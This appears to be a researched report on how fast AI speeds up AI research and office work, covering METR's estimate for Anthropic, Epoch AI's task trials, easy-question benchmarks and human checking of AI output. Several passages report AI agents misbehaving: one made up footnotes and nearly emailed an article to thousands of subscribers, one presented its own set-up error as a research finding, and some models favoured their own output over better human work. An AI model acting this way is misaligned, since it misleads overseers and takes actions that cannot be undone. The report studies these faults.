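Amdahl's law, which Amodei mentioned to Patel, also shows how much a small share of human work can slow a whole project. If AI does 90 days' worth of a 100-day project 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 days. The remaining human work still takes 10 days, so the project takes 10.9 days and goes about 9 times faster. If AI does 99 days' worth at the same speed, the project takes 0.99 days plus one day of human work, and goes about 50 times faster.

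| Share of work that AI does | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the 90% case, people account for 10 of the remaining 10.9 days. Making the AI ten times faster would save less than a day, whereas giving it nine of the ten days of human work would save almost nine. A lab in that position would therefore gain much more from models that need less direction and checking than from faster ones. The difference between level 4 and level 5 on Epoch's scale determines whether human working speed limits how fast the work can go.

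In Anthropic's figures, Claude led 26% of the work. By the same arithmetic, if that work took up 26% of working time and Claude did it instantly while nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times faster. Most of any larger gain must come from work that people and Claude do together. If a tenth of the work did not speed up at all, the rest would have to go six times faster for the whole to go four times faster.

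Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but they do not. A researcher who no longer writes code can steer five projects instead of one. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good research taste, people who spend most of their time choosing directions can explore far more than before. But they may run out of attention or good questions.

Computing power would limit progress even if no people were involved. Experiments need chips, and writing code faster does not make the chips run faster, so forecasters distinguish the speed of labour from the speed of progress. Redwood Research's author guesses that the pace of AI progress would double if staff worked about five times faster. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. Better taste in experiments eases the computing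 limit, since a lab that needs half the chip time for each result has in effect doubled its chips. TasteVal's figure of 2.3 may therefore matter more to the forecast than the 90% figure for code, if it holds for experiments much larger than one chip can run.

METR, an outside group, tried to measure the combined effect by spending eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR compared the current pace with that between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It adds that Anthropic's scores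 on a version of Epoch's benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, while scores for all developers together were rising 1.4 times as fast.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, that would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That is far more than the 15–20% speedup Amodei guessed in February, but far less than the 45-fold growth in code per engineer. Few outsiders can check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

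Anthropic's view had been close to METR's. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

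METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, where models were already strong. If models were also improving faster at work without a clear score, that would be better evidence that AI is fixing its own weaknesses, but METR did not estimate this.

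## Office and research work at Epoch AI: strong parts, unfinished wholes

Most office work can't be scored automatically, so testing whether AI can do it requires giving it real tasks and having people who know the job grade the results. Epoch AI did this with its own staff's work in February, October and November 2026. By November the best model met about four-fifths of the requirements Epoch sets for an employee, but no model had completed a single task to the full standard.

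### From three tasks to eleven

Epoch AI began this work because even good benchmarks seemed to give a misleading impression. OpenAI had built GDPval, a benchmark of realistic job tasks from across the US economy, with help from hundreds of experts. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho pointed out that AI matched the experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark's release, while AI's effect on the economy remained small. He blamed the need to run benchmarks quickly and often, which favours neat tasks with clear boundaries.

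Ho picked three tasks that Epoch staff had actually done, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get AI agents to do it, and judged whether he would use the result. He wouldn't have used any of them. Claude Code rebuilt the website for an economic model with over forty parameters, and the site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked passable but had something wrong in almost every part. The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch's website, which takes Ho about two tedious hours. One agent couldn't copy and paste the whole text. Another copied it but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

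In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported on a larger version, called the Epoch Automation Reports, in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). It had one attempt at each task, without help.

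Epoch graded the results by hand against rubrics that list what it would look for in an employee's work. A model's score is the percentage of those items it met. Only a score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over.

### What 65% and 82% mean

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with 65% each. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it. The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with clearly defined tasks.

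The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are nearly level on Epoch's general index of ability. In October, GPT-6 Astra had been slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two had tied on Epoch's work tasks. In both months, the index would have been little help in choosing a model for this kind of work.

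Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, and such analysis is a large part of what Epoch publishes. In November, for example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed an estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. A contractor's level must be lower than the employee standard, which no model met on any task. It is still useful, because an organisation that would have paid a contractor can use the model instead, and it would presumably have checked the contractor's work too.

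A score of 82% sounds nearly finished, but Epoch can use a piece of work as it stands only if everything in it is right at once. Suppose a rubric has n items, and a model meets each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it meets them all is pⁿ. For a rubric of 20 items this gives:

| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 1 in 5,500 |
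| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The number 20 is only an illustration, and real faults tend to cluster in particular tasks. But the pattern explains how a model can improve by 17 points without finishing any task, and why finished tasks could start to appear quickly once scores pass 90%.

A test outside Epoch showed a similar gap. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, whose 91 tasks come from projects lasting several weeks. Models have to work from thousands of scattered emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5, an older model than the ones Epoch tested, met the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on just 3% of tasks.

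Hong and colleagues expect models to reach 100% on one task after another, and staff to hand over each task when that happens. They also warn that a 65% score may not mean the models are 65% of the way there, because the models may have met the easiest rubric items first. If so, the last few items could take longer than all the others.

### One experiment from start to finish

In one October task, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other AI models. The work involved a pilot experiment, a small trial that researchers use to find faults in their method before running the full version. A human colleague would have had several chances to step in.

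The first was at the planning stage, where Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into experiments someone could act on. A supervisor would often have had to narrow the idea before any experiment ran.

Astra then set too low a limit on how much text each tested model could produce (its token budget). Current models usually write out a lot of reasoning before they answer, so a model that hits the limit too early never gives an answer. Someone who had run many such tests could have told Astra in one sentence roughly how much to allow.

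When the experiment ran, 22% of the runs returned no answer. The problem was probably easiest to fix at this point. A researcher who opened a few of the empty runs could have seen that they had reached the limit, then raised the limit and rerun them.

Astra noticed the failures but treated them as a key finding about what the tested models could do, when its own set-up was at fault. Suppose 78 of 100 runs finished and 39 gave the right answer. The models would be right in half of the runs where they had room to answer, but counting the runs left empty by Astra's budget as wrong would lower their score by 11 points, to 39%. Fable 5.1 made a related mistake in TasteVal, where it seldom measured how much its scores varied by chance.

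The mistake would have been hardest to catch for a reviewer who read only the finished report. The report would contain a precise and rather interesting number, with little to suggest that it came from a bad setting. The reviewer would have to look at the individual runs, or be suspicious enough to ask about them. Fixing the mistake takes minutes, so the human contributes mostly by knowing where to look.

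Repairs do not always take so little work. In February, Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 two rounds of feedback on its article, with about forty comments of a sentence or two each. The model added the graphs and links missing from its first draft, but it also introduced new faults, and the text was still stiff and inaccurate in places. It had also explained one surprising survey result with claims that Ho could find no support for. He decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch, so the draft and his comments had saved him no work.

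### Which human role each fault leaves open

In the November research tasks, the models repeatedly reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Hong also found that they preferred their own output to better human work. More capable models might have none of these faults, but for now each one leaves work for a person to do.

Because AI reuses ideas, people still have to choose the goals. The autumn's mathematical proofs show that AI can produce new ideas about a problem someone has already picked. But picking the problem is much of the job at Epoch, and a question that another group has already answered is not worth a month of a researcher's time.

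A model that relies on its first attempt leaves people to check the result and send it back. Human writers and designers usually do some of this themselves, rejecting a draft and starting again. Relying on a first attempt looks like the easiest of these faults to fix automatically, since a program could request five versions of everything, but somebody would still have to choose the best one.

The models' preference for their own output makes them poorly suited to that choice, and it weakens any arrangement in which AI checks AI. Anthropic, for instance, used Claude models to rate how far Claude was leading its research, and it uses Claude to review code. When a code reviewer is too generous, the bugs it misses eventually break something, which provides some outside correction, but nothing breaks when a reviewer prefers the worse of two charts. The preference could come from poor taste or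 from a bias towards whatever resembles the model's own work, and more skill might fix only the first. In either case, people still have to make the final check on this kind of work.

Models miss a report's key finding mostly because they fail to connect the parts of the work. A model can calculate every number correctly and then lead with the wrong one, because the right one depends on what readers already believe and what other groups have published. Fable 5.1's graphic design in October had much the same fault. Epoch gave the model many examples of its style, but the model produced a graph cluttered with too much information. An Epoch designer, given the same task, made a clean and simple chart. The designer had worked out what to leave out, which is hard to write down as an instruction. Ho expected progress in continual learning to help with unwritten preferences like these.

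None of these faults concerns the fourth role, authorising actions, because a bad chart does no harm until somebody publishes it. But even the formatting job, in which the agent's cursor hovered over the publish button, included a step that could not be undone once the email had gone out.

### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

Mollick tried Fable 5.2 before its launch in November and was far more impressed than Epoch's graders. He called it "Jagged AGI", defining AGI here as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. It is a lower bar than Amodei's definition of powerful AI.

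In one trial, he asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a games console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed. Fable studied the code of the keyboard's two control apps, learned how to light each key in a chosen colour and detect turns of the knob, and wrote six playable games. It did this correctly on the first try, from a single prompt.

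The business Mollick asked for was a messier test. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales representatives which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issues, and estimated its chances of success at 20–40%. Then, at a sensible point, it asked permission to start sending public-records requests to local governments. Mollick told it to stop at a demonstration because he worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them something of quality in return, a problem Fable's plan had not dealt with.

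Mollick found gaps similar to Epoch's. While building the course on Auden's syllabus, Fable had critic agents go over every word and fact-checking agents compare claims with the sources. Mollick found no major errors, but the automated checks had missed that the first version was joyless. Fable had also read Auden's published scholarship and annotated the poems with his remarks. Yet when Mollick asked it to explain why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it wrote confident readings that ignored what Auden had said about them, so a reader who knew Auden had to make the connection.

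Mollick saw something close to AGI while Epoch's graders failed every task partly because he let the model decide what to make. He asked for the most impressive thing he could share, or for a business of any kind, so the model could stick to what it did well. Epoch needed particular charts and reports in its own style. Mollick could also ask for another version of the course, while Epoch's models had only one try. He judged the business by whether it would have impressed him coming from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. That is a high standard for a plan, but meeting it is little evidence that the model could run the company.

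One of his trials counts against Epoch's finding about reused ideas. He asked Fable to find an unsolved empirical problem in entrepreneurship research and work on it, and Mowshowitz thought the result was interesting and useful. This is only one project and a brief verdict, but a model that always reused old ideas would be unlikely to produce such a result.

### Harder problems, and a different winner

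GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers more fields than Epoch does and ranks the two leading models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues made its 206 tasks with 14 specialist data companies, as they describe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). The 11 fields are chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, AI alignment and recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to improve AI. They left out fields such as government and real estate because they wanted to measure work valuable enough to justify paying for the most expensive models.

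Scores are low. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12% at the launch on 1 November. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 19.3%, Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 10.9%.

Two features of the scoring lower these numbers. In law and finance, tasks are normally pass or fail, so a nearly complete answer earns nothing. Some models also have safety classifiers, separate programs that block work on dangerous subjects, and a blocked task counts as a failure. Blocking affects biology, cybersecurity and alignment, and Kan and colleagues think it probably explains why a Gemini model came first in biology. They published a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance, and OpenAI led that one too. A customer still needs a person to do a blocked task, even if the model could have done it.

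Oddly, Astra wins here but loses by 17 points at Epoch. This is probably partly because GDPx rewards solving a very hard problem, whereas Epoch's graders also ask whether a colleague could use the document. Kan and colleagues call OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant to work with, and believe this explains many users' poor ratings of Astra more than any lack of intelligence does. They also found Astra weak at software engineering, so its lead does not extend to every field. As long as rankings change this much between kinds of work, someone has to coordinate by deciding which model gets which job.

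### How far the Epoch result reaches

Epoch is a small organisation that studies AI, and its 11 tasks may not resemble the work of a hospital or an insurance office. The models had one attempt at each task, so luck affects the scores. If every task counts equally, a mishap that cuts one score from 80% to 30% lowers the average by four to five points. It would take several such mishaps to explain the 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra.

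The standard is strict. Ho thought it a bit harsh to judge Claude on a first draft, because he usually gets plenty of comments from colleagues before he publishes. A fairer comparison would give the model the same comments and measure how long people spent writing them. Ho tried this in February and it went badly, but he used a much older model.

Epoch also removes tasks once AI can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This selection partly explains why no model met the standard on any task. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, it could automate a growing share of its work while its reports continue to show failures.

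Results outside Epoch are changing quickly too. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes paid freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, at least as well as a professional did, as judged by human evaluators. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about double the rate of Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still fell short of the professional on more than four in five projects, though it has since had successors.

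In February, Ho gave even odds that AI would manage his three tasks by dates between late 2027 and early 2029. He expected the article to take AI the longest, although he found it easier than building the website himself. His reasons were that nobody can score good writing reliably and that software pays better. He did not expect to lose his job once AI could do all three tasks. For example, Epoch's staff have mostly prepared for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If Claude became better at writing them, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the conversation, and Ho would spend his time on that.

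## Questions that are easy for people: errors that remain at the bottom

Epoch's tasks would be hard for many professionals. Other researchers test AI on tasks that most people can do without training, such as counting objects in a picture or following a rope by eye. Mistakes on these easy tasks matter for Amodei's forecast because a remote worker does many small, easy tasks in a day, and a manager seldom thinks to check them.

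### Ceiling and floor

Most benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, the best it can do. Some allow several tries at each problem and count a single success as enough. A model's floor is the performance that people can depend on every time. If a model has probability p of being right on each try, and the tries are independent, then over k tries

chance of at least one right answer (ceiling) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

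chance that every answer is right (floor) = pᵏ

A model that answers a question correctly 97% of the time is almost certain to be right at least once in five tries, but its chance of being right all five times is only about 86% (0.97⁵).

Whether a model's best or worst performance matters more depends on how easily someone can check the work. The autumn's mathematical proofs depended on best performance. A proof checker can pick one valid proof out of a thousand attempts, so the 999 failures only use up computing time. An office that asks an agent to read a scanned form usually has no such checker, so it can count only on the agent's worst performance.

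### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) directly tests models on questions that are easy for people. Its 544 questions cover skills such as counting, simple arithmetic and following instructions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. To get it, a model has to read the sign, count to the third letter of each of the five words and identify that letter's colour.

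The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants with the same logic but different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries, or 16 right answers in all. The model can't use code or search the web.

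The best five of the 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. With repeated tries, they could solve every family at least once, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, outside the top five, but it beat Astra by 17 points on Epoch's office work. Reliability on easy questions was therefore a poor guide to which model did better work at Epoch.

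### Why the errors are not independent

The 85.8% average happens to match the calculation for five tries, but the exam requires 16 right answers. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The leading models did much better, so their errors must cluster in certain families.

About 3% of the leading models' answers were wrong. Nearly all of those errors must be in the 14% of families that the models failed, so roughly one in five of their answers in those families was wrong.

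Errors cluster because whatever makes a question hard is still there on the next try. If the glow from one neon letter spills onto its neighbour, the model receives the same blurred colours each time. Chance affects the words it generates, so it may get a borderline case right on one try and wrong on the next, but it will almost never get a clear case wrong. The variants share much of the difficulty because they require the same skill.

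When errors cluster, as with METR's long tasks, people can concentrate on the kinds of work that tend to go wrong. If most of the receipts an agent misread were handwritten, an office could send handwritten receipts to a person. The agent could also read every receipt twice and report any disagreement. In a group where each reading has an independent one-in-five chance of being wrong, a second reading would expose about four fifths of the errors. It wouldn't catch errors that the agent repeats the same way every time, and many errors are probably somewhere between random and fixed.

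### How the questions were chosen

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The five included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were current in the spring. The question also had to be simple, and a failure had to look absurd for such a capable model. The questions are therefore not a random sample of easy ones.

Choosing questions this way raises the error rate. Suppose that, out of 1,000 easy questions, every model errs at random 1% of the time on 990 and half the time on the other ten. The overall error rate is about 1.5%. Five models with four tries each have 20 chances to fail each question, so the filter keeps virtually all of the ten hard questions and about 180 of the others. The error rate on these 190 questions is about 3.6%, more than twice the original rate.

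In this example, most of the questions got through the filter because a model was unlucky. If the same models took the exam again, they would score higher than they did during the selection, without having improved. The exam therefore can't show how often a model fails at ordinary easy tasks, or how much newer models have improved since the spring. It is better evidence about which kinds of error remain.

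The selection also favoured people because, according to Faisal, at least three of four human raters had to get each original question right. Even so, the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, less than the best models, so the fair comparison for an AI system is with a person who makes some mistakes. People might still be more consistent than the models over repeated attempts, but a single attempt can't show that.

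Google is also running a competition for everyday questions that current models get wrong, and may use the winning entries in later versions of the exam. That could keep the exam hard as models improve, much as Epoch keeps its test hard by removing tasks that AI has learned to do.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) argues that researchers should establish whether people can solve a question without regard to how models do on it. Models still showed consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 short visual questions, so the selection of questions that models fail can't be the whole explanation for AI's trouble with easy pictures.

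### Tracing a rope

Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers on their exam. Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Even if every other error fell on a text question, the error rate on questions with images would still be about twice the rate on text questions. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%.

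Zhang, Tao and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested these visual skills in July in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026). Their benchmark, ActiveVision, has 17 tasks with five items each. One item shows a tangled rope with a green "S" at one end. The model has to follow the rope through every crossing to the other end and list the labelled points along the way.

People do this by looking back at the picture repeatedly, using what they have just seen to decide where to look next. Current models convert the picture only once, into a fixed series of visual tokens, although they can shift their attention among those tokens as they reason. ActiveVision makes it hard to rely on a summary in words by using irregular shapes and curves in arbitrary positions. Describing the rope's route, for instance, would take far longer than following it. A program draws the shapes and curves,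 which also gives Zhang and colleagues the exact answer, and an image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic photograph.

GPT-5.5 did best of the six models, solving nine of the 85 items (10.6%). Claude Fable 5 solved three (3.5%). Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. All six models failed all five rope items, which all three people got right.

Zhang and colleagues required an exact answer, so a count of 11 scored zero when the answer was 12. The models were usually much further off. When listing things along a path, they typically went wrong within the first step or two. They counted too few objects in crowded scenes, and the shortfall grew with the number of objects. They usually missed the differences between two similar panels.

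More reasoning helped very little. Raising GPT-5.5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased the cost per item nearly a hundredfold but lifted its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%. At the lowest setting, it scored 2.4% with or without the picture. On Humanity's First Exam, too, extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

The leading models on Humanity's First Exam solved every family of questions at least once, so their problem was inconsistency. On ActiveVision, models would seldom have reached a right answer even with more attempts.

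But OpenAI and Anthropic have both released successors to the models that Zhang and colleagues tested on ActiveVision, so current models may score higher than 10.6%. ActiveVision also focuses on a suspected weakness and has only 85 items. That is enough to establish the gap between the tested models and people, but the six-item difference between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 could easily be due to chance.

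### What code can measure

A model that can't count shapes by looking may be able to write a program that counts them. The program can separate the shapes from the background by colour, then count the connected patches. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving three coding agents the same 85 items and letting them write and run code.

| | Items solved | Time per item | Computing cost per item |
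|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 50.6% | 13.9 minutes | $7.63 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 37.6% | 12.5 minutes | $2.74 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 24.7% | 14.7 minutes | $4.23 |
| Three people, without tools | 96.1% | 34 seconds | none |

The agents did best at comparing shapes, because a program can cut out one shape and measure it against another. Following paths was still hard. Of the 25 path-following items, Fable 5 solved ten, Opus 4.8 three and GPT-5.5 one. None solved any of the five items that asked how many separate loops were in a tangle.

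Shadows and rough textures caused many of the failures. In one item, an agent had to find the path between two openings in a hedge maze. Its code converted the photograph to black and white and misclassified a shadowed hedge as a path, so the route it found joined two openings that the hedge separated. The agent drew this route on the picture and accepted it. A person would have seen at a glance that the line went through a hedge, but the agent needed the code because it couldn't see well enough to check the result.

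Newer models with tools still have trouble with difficult images. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports November results on 161 questions about scientific images, with models able to run code and inspect the images closely. The top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 of the questions (64%) correctly on all three tries. More tool use did not always help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% versus 59%. The questions require scientific interpretation as well as accurate perception, so they don't measure how well AI reads pictures that anyone can read.

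### Which failures matter for remote work

Most of the information in an ordinary office job also exists as text or data, so an agent doesn't have to get it from a picture. If a manager wants to know how many invoices are overdue, the agent can use code to count the spreadsheet rows exactly. It can often read a web page's underlying text instead of looking at the screen. For work like this, miscounting mugs in a photograph is a minor weakness. The agent can also use simple programs to do arithmetic and count the letters in a word.

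The failures matter more when the picture is the only record. Zhang and colleagues cite inspecting wiring, reading floor plans and finding changes in satellite images. A company could equip its agent with software designed for one of these jobs, which might work much better than code the agent writes on the spot. Someone would still have to check that the software worked on the company's pictures, with their own shadows and smudges.

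An agent also needs to see well enough to check its own visual work. Code can detect overlapping labels on a chart if someone has thought to test for them. A person looking at the finished chart may notice a fault that nobody wrote a test for, such as an arrow pointing at the wrong line.

Powerful AI, as Amodei describes it, would have to handle video better than the most capable humans. A system that couldn't follow a rope in a photograph would not meet that standard, even if few employers noticed. His virtual biologist could get much of its data from instruments as numbers, but its daily work would also include counting cells and tracing nerve fibres through microscope images. Those tasks require the same scanning and tracing that ActiveVision tests.

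## Whether a human checker improves the result

The usual reason for having a person check an AI's work is that AI abilities are uneven. This reasoning assumes that people know where to look and can recognise an error. Experiments cast doubt on both assumptions, although a few ways of dividing the work between a person and an AI have produced better results than either achieved alone.

### A model of uneven quality

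The economist Joshua Gans has put the problem of knowing where to look into mathematical form. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answers at scattered points and has to guess in between, by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. The true answers wander randomly between the points. For a task x between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

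σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at either point and largest halfway, and doubling the length of a gap doubles the error at its middle.

If known points are scattered at random along the line, with λ per unit of length, the average gap between them is 1/λ. But the gap that a task falls in has an average length of 2/λ, because long gaps take up more of the line. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but people crossing the bridge spend four fifths of their walk on the long spans, so the average span length over their walk is 6.8 metres. In the same way, a benchmark that gives every topic equal weight can make a model look more reliable than its users find it.

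Averaged over tasks, the squared error is 1/(3λ). Gans sets the user's gain from relying on the AI at

U(x) = 1 − σ²(x)/q

where q is the largest error at which the AI is still worth using. It is small when mistakes are costly. A user who can't see where the known points are has to make one decision for all tasks, and should rely on the AI only if

R = 3λq ≥ 1

A user who can see σ²(x) for each task relies on the AI only where σ²(x) is below q, and gains something at any value of R. The formulas imply that at R = 1, where a user without this information just breaks even, the informed user hands over about 60% of tasks and gets about a third of the benefit of an error-free AI.

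Gans treats progress in AI as a rise in λ. This shrinks all the gaps by the same proportion, so errors become smaller everywhere but the gaps remain as uneven as before. For other patterns of spacing, the average squared error is (1 + CV²)/(6λ), where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. CV is 1 for random spacing and 0 for even spacing, so a developer could halve the average squared error by spreading the same amount of knowledge evenly instead of randomly.

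Gans's model is purely theoretical and isn't fitted to any real AI system. It shows why a tool's average quality isn't enough to decide whether to rely on it, because two people with the same tool and the same tasks can reasonably decide differently if one of them knows the tool's weak spots. Learning those weak spots takes practice, and Gans shows that the learning is slow when tasks vary in many ways.

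### What a check has to achieve

Gans's users either rely on the AI or do without it, but they could also use it and check the result. Suppose an AI is right on 99% of one half of an office's tasks and 61% of the other half. An error costs 60 minutes, and a check costs 10 minutes and catches every error. A check is worthwhile if

chance of an error × cost of an error > cost of a check

which here means a chance of error above one in six. Without checks, errors cost an average of 0.6 minutes per task on the strong half (0.01 × 60) and 23.4 minutes on the weak half (0.39 × 60).

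| Minutes per task | Strong half | Weak half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0.6 | 23.4 | 12 |
| Check everything | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Check only the weak half | 0.6 | 10 | 5.3 |

A user who knows which half of the tasks the AI is weak on checks only those, which takes an average of 5.3 minutes per task across both halves. A user who knows only that the AI is right 80% of the time has to check everything, at 10 minutes per task. Knowing where the AI is weak therefore saves almost half the time without any improvement to the AI.

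If accuracy on the weak half rose to 90%, errors there would waste an average of 6 minutes per task. A check takes longer than that, so neither user should check anything, even though the AI would still be ten times as likely to err on the weak half as on the other. Uneven ability therefore justifies a checker only when errors on the weak tasks waste more time than checking them would take.

Real checkers also miss errors. A check that catches a share d of the errors on the weak half saves 23.4 × d minutes, so it must catch at least 43% of them to repay its 10 minutes. For the user who can't tell the halves apart, the figure is 83%. And people sometimes overrule an answer that was right. If the AI errs with probability e, and the checker catches a share d of the errors but spoils a share f of the correct answers, accuracy changes by

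e × d − (1 − e) × f

A checker can more easily make the results worse when the AI is better. A person who catches half the errors on the strong half does harm if they spoil more than about one correct answer in 200. On the weak half, they could spoil almost a third of the correct answers and still improve the results.

### The consultants' experiment

The jagged frontier got its name from a 2023 experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic consulting tasks. Some worked without AI, some had OpenAI's GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. A journal published the study in March 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026).

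One set of 18 tasks, about inventing and marketing a new shoe, suited GPT-4. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of these tasks than those without it, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% better. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on an earlier test improved by 31%, compared with 11% for those in the upper half, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

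The other task was to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The correct answer depended on details in the interview notes, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts. Harvard Business School attributes this to over-reliance, since consultants tended to follow the AI's analysis to the wrong conclusion.

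AI also made the wrong answers more convincing. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation for coherence and persuasiveness. Among consultants who had chosen the wrong brand, those with AI scored about 1.5 points higher on a ten-point scale. A manager who read only the recommendation would have had more trouble spotting the mistake.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues built the brand task to be hard for GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show how common such tasks are, and newer models might well solve it. The experiment is better evidence about people, because many of the participants could not tell whether the task was within GPT-4's abilities, even though they were experts doing familiar work.

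### Are two heads better than one?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* of 370 results from 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23). In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Margondai, Rader and colleagues point out that the second result varied with which partner was stronger. When the human was stronger, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

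There were reasons to think this would not last. Most of the experiments used older systems that sorted or scored things, not chatbots. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the combinations showed gains in creating content, and that the overall loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

The loss also appears in newer evidence. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for, read and pool experiments with generative AI. By October they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results allow the second comparison, because few experimenters measure the AI alone. Without the outliers, the loss is smaller but remains (g = −0.20).

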